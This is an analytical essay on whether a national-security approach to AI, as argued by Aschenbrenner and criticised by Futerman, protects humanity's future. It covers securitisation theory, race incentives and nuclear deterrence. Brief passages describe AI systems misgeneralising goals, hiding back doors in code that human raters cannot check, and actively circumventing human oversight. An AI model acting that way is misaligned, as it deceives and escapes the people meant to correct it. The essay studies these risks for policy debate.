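# Does a national security approach to AI protect humanity's long-term future?

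## The question and the exchange it came from

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence could one day kill everyone or leave humanity permanently worse off, but they disagree about what governments should do. One camp wants the United States and its allies to build the most advanced systems first, and to guard them like nuclear secrets, because a dictatorship might otherwise get there ahead of them. The other camp thinks that a government which treats AI this way starts the race it hopes to win, and rules out agreements that might have made everyone safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), and his critic Gideon Futerman argued about this in the summer of 2024. Both took the danger seriously.

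### Superintelligence and how it might arrive

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is usually expected to come first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. AI companies have themselves warned about superintelligence. In 2023 OpenAI wrote, in a post recruiting researchers to work on the problem, that superintelligence could arrive this decade and could lead to human extinction.

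The step might be short. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any person at such work could design an even better machine. He called the result an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. In the chapter of his essay titled *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods were roughly tripling the efficiency of AI training each year (about half an order of magnitude). He then supposed that companies could soon run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers on their chips. If a millionfold increase in research effort sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of improvement (five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000) would fit into one year.

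The tenfold figure is a guess. AI research needs computing power for experiments, and the automated researchers would have no more of it than the human ones. Aschenbrenner regards this as the most important bottleneck, but he argues that better-chosen experiments with fewer bugs would get ten times as much out of the same chips. The best counterargument he had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics already studying machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading companies if extra research effort speeds things up so much. The figure matters because, if the explosion turns out slow, a country that is a few months ahead gains much less from its lead than Aschenbrenner supposes.

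### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Developers train the system rather than writing those aims into it line by line, and training can instil the wrong aim without anyone noticing. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old spot.

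Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, explains in his chapter *Superalignment* why the problem gets harder as systems improve. In the method that made ChatGPT usable, people rate a system's outputs, and training reinforces whatever they rated well. That works while the raters understand what they are rating. But if a superhuman system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, a rater would have no idea whether the code contained a hidden back door. Aschenbrenner believes that researchers can solve this, but that failure during a fast intelligence explosion could easily be catastrophic.

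Alignment in this sense leaves open whose aims the system should serve. Bengio and colleagues note that the word can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society. A system perfectly aligned with a dictator does what the dictator intends, so solving the technical problem would not by itself make the future safe.

Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems, though researchers differ on how severe it must be. Bengio and colleagues require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, whereas *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes systems that their developers can no longer reliably predict or steer. That paper also discusses the distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, and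 passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI. One reason people do so is competitive pressure, so a race between states could cause loss of control even if no AI system resisted oversight.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider it implausible, either because AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others find even human extinction plausible.

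### Two ways to lose the future

Protecting the long-term future means keeping good prospects open for people alive now and for all the generations that could follow. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of those prospects. The glossary in *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) records that people who work on alignment use the term for extinction alone. The wider sense is the useful one for this dispute because much of Aschenbrenner's case concerns a future in which humanity survives.

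Aschenbrenner fears a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who could desert or join a coup. In the chapter *The free world must prevail*, he describes a ruler with a robotic army and police that obey only him, while AI systems check each citizen for disloyalty with near-perfect lie detection. Unlike past dictatorships, this one might never end. This is an example of lock-in, in which one ruler, regime or set of values becomes practically impossible to remove. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that irreversible loss of control need not mean extinction, and could instead leave humanity marginalised indefinitely.

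People who mainly fear uncontrolled AI have a reason to slow every country down, including their own, while those who mainly fear a permanent dictatorship have a reason to hurry if they trust the country that is ahead. Most people in this debate fear both, and much of their disagreement is over which to fear more. They may not have long to settle it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an intelligence explosion would force decisions that shape how well the future goes, far faster than human institutions are designed to handle.

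### What governments can guard

A trained AI system is a large file of numbers called weights, which the research institute RAND describes as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Producing the weights takes enormous amounts of data and computing power. But once you have them, generating a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) usually costs less than half a cent, Sella Nevo, a specialist in the security of AI models, told the podcast 80,000 Hours. Someone who steals the weights also escapes the monitoring and other safeguards that a company puts around its own service.

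In this debate, a country's lead is the time by which its most advanced AI is ahead of its nearest rival's, and a single theft could erase it. Aschenbrenner writes in *Lock down the labs* that his greatest worry is perhaps that China or another adversary will steal the weights of an automated AI researcher on the eve of an intelligence explosion. Protecting the weights from a determined state would be very hard and, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), would take a level of security never seen before.

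Chips are easier to control because nobody can copy one over a network. Companies need vast numbers of specialised chips to train and run the best models, and US export controls restrict which chips American firms may sell to China. Aschenbrenner praised these controls in 2024. He guessed that they had perhaps tripled Chinese companies' computing costs, but complained that American companies were leaking research secrets worth as much.

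### Aschenbrenner, Futerman and a reader

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis, he says that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and that the company treated this as a leak. On 4 June he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page series of essays, and launched an AGI investment fund alongside it.

He calls his position AGI realism and sums it up in three tenets in his closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up". He argues that an American lead would stop authoritarian governments from using superintelligence to conquer others or entrench themselves, and would leave time to make the technology safe. He considers the dangers real but manageable, and thinks it fanciful to hope for a safety treaty between rivals in a close race.

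Futerman replied in July with "Against Aschenbrenner". He objected that Aschenbrenner presents the race as a fact when his own essay helps create it. He argued that if governments come to believe national survival depends on superintelligence, they will race whether or not a serious rival exists. Scholars call this move securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures. Futerman wanted governments to see advanced AI first of all as a threat to everyone. He cited historical work by the political scientist Nathan Sears to argue that great powers have tended to fail against such threats when they put national security first.

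A reader of that essay thought it mistook a means for an end. In the reader's view, Aschenbrenner wants America to lead because he thinks that is the best way to safeguard humanity's future, and the reader could cite a passage where he says he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are". The reader also objected that Futerman treated the matter as a choice between narratives, when governments respond to incentives. If each side can gain a lot by cheating, an agreement may collapse however people describe the danger.

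Futerman conceded part of this. He had missed the passage in which Aschenbrenner argues against a treaty, and he admitted that his case would not convince anyone who firmly believed that cooperation is very difficult, that alignment is fairly easy and that an American lead matters most. But he thought Aschenbrenner had defended these assumptions poorly, and he held to his main claim that a race for humanity's sake has the same effects as a race for the nation's. The reader agreed that Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of international cooperation, but wanted an argument that the national security approach was more dangerous, on balance, than trying to cooperate and possibly failing.

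### What the exchange left open

Three questions come out of this, and people in the debate often answer one as though they had answered another.

Even if Aschenbrenner wants to protect everyone, his strategy might fail if the lead proves too short to use or if rivals respond by taking more risks. Whether it works also depends on how soon AGI arrives. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, doubted that AGI would arrive by 2027 and warned that leaders who expect the contest to end within a few years could justify almost anything to win it. He argued that if they had a decade, they would not need desperate measures and could use the time for alignment research and for building trust between states.

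Aschenbrenner hopes for a world in which people with radically different values can all flourish, which sounds like an aim for all of humanity. He also writes that the United States must win, which is a national aim. The two are compatible only if the winner would let others flourish, including people who had no say in the outcome.

It seems reasonable to ask what an adviser wants, and what he gains if people believe him, because outsiders cannot inspect what AI companies know and governments will have to take some of these claims partly on trust. His motives do not settle whether he is right, since someone who stands to profit can still make a valid argument, and someone who sincerely wants to save humanity can still propose a bad strategy.

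In late 2026 these questions bear on decisions that governments cannot put off for long. 2027, the year in which Aschenbrenner thought AGI "strikingly plausible", is less than three months away. His combination of aims has also found supporters in the armed forces. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a US military journal, calls on the "Free World" both to win the race to AGI and to avert the existential risks that would remain for any winner. Officials who decide on chip exports, security at AI companies or talks with Beijing may be unable to do both, and will need a view on which comes first.

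## Whose survival is to be protected, and from what

Futerman's charge that Aschenbrenner helps to create the race he describes rests on a theory about how governments come to treat something as a matter of security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory most fully in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They belonged to the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars who studied how an issue leaves ordinary politics, where a government weighs it against its other goals, and becomes one for which people accept measures they would normally refuse.

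### How something becomes a security issue

Securitisation starts when a speaker with some authority claims that something threatens the survival of a thing the audience values, which the theory calls the referent object. This is usually a state, but it can be a religion, a civilisation or the human species. The speaker adds that the danger is urgent and that escaping it requires breaking the normal rules, perhaps by working in secret or suspending rights. These claims are a securitising move, and the issue becomes securitised only if the people whose consent matters accept them.

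Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) give a recent example in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of AGI. The commission is the speaker, Congress is the audience, the United States is the referent object and the programme is the exceptional measure. The recommendation did not securitise AI by itself, because Congress could ignore it.

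The theory treats this kind of talk as an action. The 1998 book, quoted in a textbook chapter from E-International Relations, compares it to betting, making a promise and naming a ship, all of which people do by saying the words. An issue can therefore become securitised whether or not the danger is real. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, securitisation shows only that the portrayal of danger persuaded people.

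Futerman illustrates this with two neighbouring countries. Country A builds a coal power plant near the border, and its smoke kills ten of country B's citizens every year. Nobody would expect B to bomb the plant. If A instead fired a missile that killed five people, B might bomb the launch site. The plant kills more people, but only the missile counts as a security matter, so the number of deaths cannot determine what counts as one.

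I don't think the example shows quite as much as Futerman wants. B also learns from a missile that A is hostile and may fire again, and retaliation might deter the next one. Those are facts about the situation, not only ways of describing it. Futerman grants that material facts make some things easier to securitise than others, but he holds that the framing is decisive.

Stritzel (2007) found internal tensions in how securitization theory relates the speaker, the speech and the audience, and thought parts of the theory too vague. With AI it is hard to say who the audience is, because a president can do a good deal by executive order without persuading Congress, and private companies own the systems.

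### Referent objects larger than a state

The Copenhagen School had mostly studied states and similar groups that regard one another as friends or enemies. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) places these groups at the middle level of world politics, between individuals and the world as a whole. The school had expected most securitisation to happen at this level, because groups can easily present each other as threats, but someone who speaks for the whole system struggles to find an audience.

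The 2009 article introduced the term macrosecuritisation for cases in which the referent object is larger than a state, such as the West, socialism, Islam or all of humanity. A macrosecuritisation can also subordinate smaller conflicts to a larger concern. Futerman notes that the Cold War confrontation between the blocs often limited regional rivalries. He hopes that a shared fear of superintelligence could likewise limit the rivalry between the United States and China, although the Cold War had this effect by setting two camps against each other, and he would need a fear that both camps share.

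This puts the humanity framing at a disadvantage. A nation can define itself against another nation, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that a clear opponent strengthens a group's sense of identity. This may be why states and civilisations last longer as referent objects than humanity does. The same effect would also help explain the failures Sears found among great powers.

### Four combinations

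People who argue about the national security approach often confuse two questions. One is whether to put the nation's survival or humanity's first, and the other is whether the danger comes from a rival state or from the AI itself. Answering one does not settle the other, and there are texts for all four combinations of answers.

A text can put the nation first and treat a rival country as the danger. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created to advise the President and Congress, did this in its 2019 report. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count 696 references to China in that report. If China's progress is the danger, the natural remedies are to move faster than China, keep secrets from it and give the military a large role. On this view, rules that slow down American companies seem to help China.

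AI can also endanger the nation regardless of who builds it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, addressed security risks from AI systems themselves, including in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. It required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results. This was a national security measure that restrained American companies.

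A stranger example is *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025), the text of a speech that a psychology professor gave in Washington in September 2025. The conference drew about 1,200 people, many of them Trump administration staff. The professor told an audience that cares about borders that it should worry about digital ones. He said superintelligent systems "won't be American in any meaningful sense", will not assimilate, and will take everyone's jobs. He therefore called for strict regulation and treaties to stop all development of superintelligence worldwide. He answered the objection that China would build it instead by saying that an American superintelligence would also ruin everything Americans value, and that Xi Jinping might come to see the same danger in a Chinese one.

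The talk is a mixed case, because geoffreymiller also put the survival of the species first on his list. It still shows that someone can argue to nationalists, in nationalist terms, for the global ban that many internationalists want. But he also treated some people as enemies, calling developers of superintelligence traitors to the nation. The commenter Kaj Sotala objected that the talk demonised much of the AI safety community as well, and geoffreymiller replied that moral stigma was the main tool available.

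Aschenbrenner appears to be the clearest example of someone who wants to protect humanity from a rival state. The permanent dictatorship he fears would be a disaster for people everywhere, and he writes of a duty to the free world "and all of humanity". But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class his essay as national securitisation, arguing that it presents the free world as the thing to protect and the United States as its threatened representative. Futerman answers that the motive makes no difference to the effects, which is true until the race ends. Whether people want America to win for its own sake or for everyone's, they would recommend more speed and better security, but they would disagree about what the winner may do afterwards.

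The last combination is protecting humanity from AI. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, said in a one-sentence statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, issued statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice that gave more detail on what to do. The Beijing statement warned of catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes and called for joint technical research and a prudent international regime.

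Policy depends heavily on which threat a government fears, so that choice should be considered separately from whose survival to protect. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect of securitisation depends less on the referent object, meaning whose survival is to be protected, than on how people frame the threat and which measures they take. A government that fears terrorists could use AI to design a biological weapon might tighten screening of orders for synthetic DNA and require companies to limit what their models can do in biology. Although intended to protect its own citizens, these measures would also make people elsewhere safer. If the same government fears above all that a rival will build transformative AI first, it has reason to take more risks. In the extreme case, a rival might bomb the government's data centres to stop it from gaining an insurmountable advantage.

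Some measures make sense under both views. When the United States makes its companies guard their model weights against Chinese theft, it also keeps the weights away from terrorists. Futerman agrees that better security is useful, and adds that governments could require it through ordinary politics. He also makes an exception to his main argument where people see AGI itself as the threat, although he expects that perception to favour a humanity framing. The Biden order suggests that seeing AGI as a threat does not have to lead to that framing.

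Even when a government fears AI, protecting the nation may not protect humanity. A government that protects only its own population could forbid a dangerous use at home and permit it abroad. It could also decide that the best defence against dangerous AI is to own the most powerful AI, which would put it back in the race to build such systems.

### Managing a risk

Calling AI a threat of either kind suggests that somebody should defeat it, but most dangerous technologies are not treated that way. Governments license drugs and inspect aircraft, and these industries carry on under rules that people can argue about and revise. In the debate about climate change, the political scientist Olaf Corry distinguished this approach from securitisation. Other scholars had claimed that risk was simply the new security, extending exceptional measures to potential dangers and making those measures permanent.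 In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), Corry considered this a momentous change that the Copenhagen School's theory had hardly addressed.

His answer depends on what causes the harm. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, restate his distinction: a threat involves a direct causal chain that leads to harm, while a risk concerns the conditions that make future harm possible. A government that sees a foreign laboratory as a threat will try to beat it or shut it down. A government that sees AI accidents as a risk will ask what makes them likely, such as hurried testing, and build in safety margins. Such a government accepts that some risk will remain and plans to live with it for a long time.

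Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare both approaches with ordinary politics, using a scheme from research on climate adaptation:

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | direct harm to something people value | conditions that could lead to harm | something governable that people can adjust |
| What the plan should do | defend against an outside danger | improve governance and resilience | get the most benefit by trading off goods |
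| What this justifies | secrecy and unconstrained action | precautions and safety margins | compromises with other aims |

Risk management fits either referent object. The Biden order managed risks to a nation, and the Beijing statement proposed to manage risks to humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer this approach, which they think lets governments take the dangers seriously without a permanent emergency. They hope that AI can eventually move from risk management into ordinary politics. Futerman argues that the work already under way on technical standards, tests of dangerous abilities and international reports does not need a declared emergency, and he thinks that national securitisation would push it aside.

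*Politics for the day after tomorrow*, a 2012 article on global climate debates, offers some evidence that images of apocalypse rarely lead to exceptional measures and mostly advance schemes for managing risk. This finding will reassure people who worry about emergency powers. It will discourage people who think superintelligence must not be built at all, because it suggests that a government might accept their warning and respond with reporting requirements.

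Risk management also has drawbacks. Because a risk never quite goes away, unlike an enemy who can surrender, people may come to treat insecurity as normal and start watching themselves and one another. Hobson and Corry warn that preparing for every possible danger in the name of security could lead to a deeper securitisation than anyone originally wanted. Risk management also depends on adjusting rules as experience comes in, and a fast intelligence explosion would leave little time for that. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves think that a government or international agency would probably need to securitise AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. Anyone who believes that safety requires this much control cannot rely on risk management alone.

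### What 25 American texts contain

Many of these examples come from a study by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, published in a journal of the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia. They chose 25 documents and statements from three groups: US government bodies, US-based technical experts and organisations, and the press, for which they used CNN and The New York Times. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took some codes from the theory and added others after a first reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together, and interpreted the passages in their political context.

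"Security" was the most frequent of the leading codes, with 1,367 passages, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had 383 and "adversary" had 255. "Regulation" coincided with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once, whereas "militarization" coincided with "adversary" 18 times. This supports the idea that there are two ways of talking, one about enemies and armies and the other about risks and rules, but they overlap, since "militarization" also coincided with "risk" 27 times.

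The two official texts discussed above differ sharply. "Regulation" made up 20.32% of the codings in the Biden order but 3.34% in the commission's report, while "militarization" made up 1.60% in the order and 10.67% in the report. In a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, "militarization" made up 43.7%. The researchers think an institution's mandate explains much of this variation, since defence bodies look for adversaries and executive departments look for things to regulate. They left open whether the party in power made the difference, because most of the texts about threats came from Trump's first term but one of his 2020 executive orders read more like risk management. Two of the 25 texts did not securitise AI at all.

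Technical experts usually treated humanity as the thing to be protected (the "referent object"), though Aschenbrenner was an exception. Some of the study's classifications seem generous. It counts the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement as a call for exceptional action, mainly because the statement mentions nuclear war and extinction, but the statement recommends no particular measure and itself uses the word "risk".

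Twenty-five texts are also a small sample, and a long report with hundreds of mentions of China weighs heavily in the totals. The researchers thank Futerman for comments on earlier versions, so the study is not a fully independent check on his argument. More basically, the study measures only how people talk. It can show that officials who mention adversaries also mention armies, but not that the language caused a policy or that governments would have acted differently if AI had been described in other words.

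### Incentives as well as narratives

The objection that governments respond to incentives is strongest here. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the security dilemma, in which one state arms itself for defence, its neighbours cannot tell whether it plans to attack, they take precautions of their own, and everyone ends up less safe. This can happen without any government talking about existential threats.

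geoffreymiller accepts that incentives matter and argues that they favour stopping. In his picture the United States and China are racing off a cliff. Once both see the cliff, he says, neither would be tempted to cheat on a ban, because building a superintelligence in secret would be suicide.

Whether a state would gain from breaking a ban depends heavily on how dangerous its leaders believe the system is. Suppose success would bring the state a gain V, but with probability p the system destroys it, at a loss L, and keeping to the ban is worth zero. Cheating is worthwhile on average if (1 − p)V is greater than pL, or p is below V/(V + L). If the loss is nine times as large as the gain, that threshold is 10%. geoffreymiller puts the probability of doom well above 50%, so for him cheating is clearly foolish. A government that put it at 2% would be tempted to cheat, and would expect its rival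 to be tempted too.

Nobody can measure p, and leaders get their estimates partly from advisers and public debate, so Futerman is right that narratives can change what states do. But as his critics point out, speaking of humanity does not remove the possible gain. A humanity framing would change the calculation only if it convinced both governments that the danger is large.

Incentives do not make every powerful technology inevitable either. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) criticises the view that military and economic competition almost guarantees that states will build whatever gives them a strategic advantage. The United States tried to extend the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention against hostile environmental modification seems to have curtailed further research. The case suggests that restraint is possible, though extending the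 monsoon promised far less advantage than people expect from superintelligence.

### Who speaks for humanity

If policy aims to secure humanity rather than a nation, someone must speak for humanity, and Hobson and Corry object that no one can do so from a neutral position. People have long argued over who counts as human or civilised, and powerful states have justified wars and interventions as protection of human life. A policy to secure humanity could therefore serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They also doubt that the habits of national security, with its emergencies and its division into us and them, can simply be applied to the planet.

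Cremer and Kemp raise a similar worry about the researchers who study existential risk. Most of these researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, much of their money comes from very rich donors, and the field's best-known texts define catastrophe by a vision of the future that few people share. If such a group persuades governments that extinction is near, governments may respond with what Cremer and Kemp call the Stomp Reflex, in which rulers use an emergency to reassert their authority. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the surveillance it allowed outlasted the emergency. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where governments had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size of the disaster.

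Much of this evidence counts at least as strongly against the national framing. Two of their examples, the Patriot Act and the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, are national security measures. Their case against the humanity framing relies more on proposals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can stop anyone from building a catastrophic weapon. He has also argued that if a state went ahead with a technology that could end all life, outside any international control, others could treat the decision as aggression and intervene first. A government could apply that reasoning to a data centre and consider striking it, as it might if it feared losing a race.

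Cremer and Kemp think that researchers dismiss bans and moratoriums on dangerous technology too quickly, and they want ordinary citizens to deliberate over which risks to take, including in assemblies drawn from many countries. This would answer part of the objection, since more people would have a say in what counts as humanity's interest, but it would not give anyone the power to enforce the result. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out, no global authority can act for humanity, so a humanity framing depends on agreement among the major powers. For AI, that would mean agreement above all between the United States and China.

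## National security as a means to protecting everyone

Aschenbrenner does not believe that the United States and China would keep such an agreement while either could still win. He proposes to protect humanity through the success of one country instead. He makes his case across several chapters of Situational Awareness without numbering the steps, but it comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

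1. Superintelligence will give its first holder a decisive advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to overpower every rival.
2. China can compete for it.
3. A dictatorship that held superintelligence could rule permanently.
4. A safe passage through the intelligence explosion needs a comfortable lead, because countries in a close race dare not slow down.
5. No treaty would hold in a close race, because each side could gain too much by breaking it.
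6. So American leadership is the best protection for everyone, Americans or not.

The first premise supports several of the others. If a few months could decide who dominates the world, a rival's victory would be a disaster everywhere and the temptation to break a treaty would be enormous. If superintelligence brings only a large but ordinary advantage, both worries are smaller, but they remain, since a dictator could use superintelligence to police his own citizens without conquering anyone.

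The conclusion also needs a premise missing from the list, that the winner would be willing and able to protect everyone else. In Aschenbrenner's plan, once it is clear that the United States will win, it offers China and other adversaries a deal. It promises noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits if they accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. His model is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which countries received help with civilian nuclear technology and American military power backed the rules.

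*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that this plan depends on many assumptions. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence rather than start a preventive war. Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. Washington would also have to want a safety regime, and the paper finds little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned.

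Aschenbrenner's confidence varies. In the chapter that sets out the plan, he calls a healthy democratic lead "probably the safest path", but in *Parting Thoughts* he says American leadership is, realistically, "the only path to safe AGI". The first claim is much easier to defend because it requires only that the alternatives be worse on average, not that they all fail.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

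Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for something similar since his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) summarises the strategy. Democracies would first secure a lead in AI, then offer its benefits to autocracies that do not attack them. Later, AI would help people in those countries get around censorship and educate themselves, until the Chinese people bring about democratic reform on their own.

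In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the American frontier, and Amodei responded with an essay on export controls. He wrote that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, the world would be unipolar, at least for a time, with only the United States and its allies having the most powerful models. He was unsure whether this would last, but AI can help build better AI, so a temporary lead might become a durable one.

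Anthropic restated the position in a 2026 paper that describes two scenarios for 2028. The company argues that democracies must lead, that they already have a substantial lead in computing power, and that the task now is largely to avoid wasting it, mainly by withholding chips from China. Aschenbrenner also supports export controls, but he wants much more, including a rapid expansion of American electricity generation to power the largest data centres. The difference matters because withholding chips can lengthen a lead without the leader speeding up.

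Aschenbrenner and Amodei differ more over what happens to the loser. Aschenbrenner would guarantee noninterference in China's affairs. Amodei hopes that China will become a democracy, and in a January 2026 essay he advocated using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. A ruling party that fears for its power would find Aschenbrenner's offer far easier to accept. But if the United States keeps its promise, the Chinese Communist Party stays in charge, shares in the technology, and could make its rule over a large part of humanity permanent, which is the danger described in his third premise. Amodei's approach would protect more people if it worked, but it gives the Chinese government more reason to resist.

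Amodei is also more specific than Aschenbrenner about restraining the winner. In the same essay he rules out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda absolutely, even for democracies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him naming AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, since they control the data centres and the expertise and can influence many millions of users. Aschenbrenner places his hope in "the wisdom of the Framers" of the American constitution.

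In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole family of strategies, which he calls "entente", following Amodei. He argues that they are against the national security interests of the United States, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. If he is right, even someone who cares only about Americans should oppose them.

### Would a lead be decisive?

Aschenbrenner's main illustration of the first premise is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its troops had had plenty of time to dig in. An attacker normally wants three to five times as many soldiers as an entrenched defender, but the American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers. Yet it won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. He attributes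 this to a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology, such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

To apply this to superintelligence, he has to estimate how far ahead in weapons a lead in AI would put a country. He supposes that billions of automated scientists and engineers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year would then bring at least ten years of progress at the usual rate, so a country two or three years ahead in AI would be at least 20 or 30 years ahead in weapons. If progress were only three times as fast as usual, the same country would be six to nine years ahead in weapons, and the comparison with Iraq would no longer hold.

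Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's chip restrictions partly to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

Critics object that most wars are limited. A government fighting for a modest aim will use only part of its strength, so better technology may not get it what it wants. The United States was vastly better armed than the Taliban, but in 2021 it withdrew from Afghanistan and the Taliban returned to power. Even the Gulf War left Saddam Hussein ruling Iraq. Aschenbrenner could reply that he means a struggle for survival, in which both sides would commit everything and technology would matter more. That seems right about conquest. But the objection weakens his conclusion, because a United States with far superior weapons might still be unable or unwilling to make the rest of the world follow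 its safety rules.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. In earlier wars between great powers, the bigger and stronger side tended to win. Nuclear powers compete by accepting more risk of nuclear escalation, so how much a government cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its strength. The United States cannot safely invade North Korea, even though North Korea has 7% of America's population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads. Fearon concludes that a country made rich and well armed by AGI would be in much the same position towards China as the United States is towards North Korea.

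To change that, superintelligence would have to enable either a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Aschenbrenner expects it could do both. He imagines sensors that locate the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that slip across the border to sabotage launchers, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

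Fearon responds by listing countermeasures, many of which a state could take without having AGI itself. It could surround its launchers with decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If submarines were no longer safe in the oceans, China could put them in Lake Qinghai. If missile defence became perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy cities in advance, much as traffickers move drugs. A general could choose a line of attack by tossing a coin in a closed room, where an AI could not get the information it would need to predict the result.

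A disarming strike would also have to work the first time, with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together. As a hypothetical example, if a plan has 1,000 independent steps that must all succeed, and each has a 99.9% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 37% chance. An attacker could add backups, but could not be sure that they wouldn't fail for the same reason as the original steps.

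It also takes time to put an idea to use. A brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, trained units and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. Aschenbrenner replies that robots will do the work and that economies could grow by tens of percent a year, but the robots and their factories take time to build too. He estimates that the leading country's economy would leave the others far behind "within at most a decade", and that older militaries would be hopelessly outclassed within years. A rival a few months behind would have superintelligence long before then.

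So a lead of months could probably be decisive only through something that needs little manufacturing. Aschenbrenner suggests hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, along with smaller drone swarms and engineered diseases. Fearon thinks an attack on nuclear command systems would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or topple the government. He is less sure about conventional war. If one side could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling the other side's networks, its conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least for a while, but he does not know whether that is realistic.

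Fearon's argument is also limited to attempts to conquer a nuclear power or coerce it over vital interests. He accepts that better targeting could help a state seize territory in some cases, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan. An American lead could therefore matter a great deal to people in Taiwan even if it could never bring down the Chinese government.

Rendall and colleagues think Fearon is too quick to discount superintelligence on the grounds that nobody can define it. They argue that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be probable, and that people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon worries that an argument gives no guidance on policy if it allows superintelligence any power imaginable. Such an argument wouldn't support a race either, because no system of accountability would be strong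 enough for anyone to trust even their own government with such powers.

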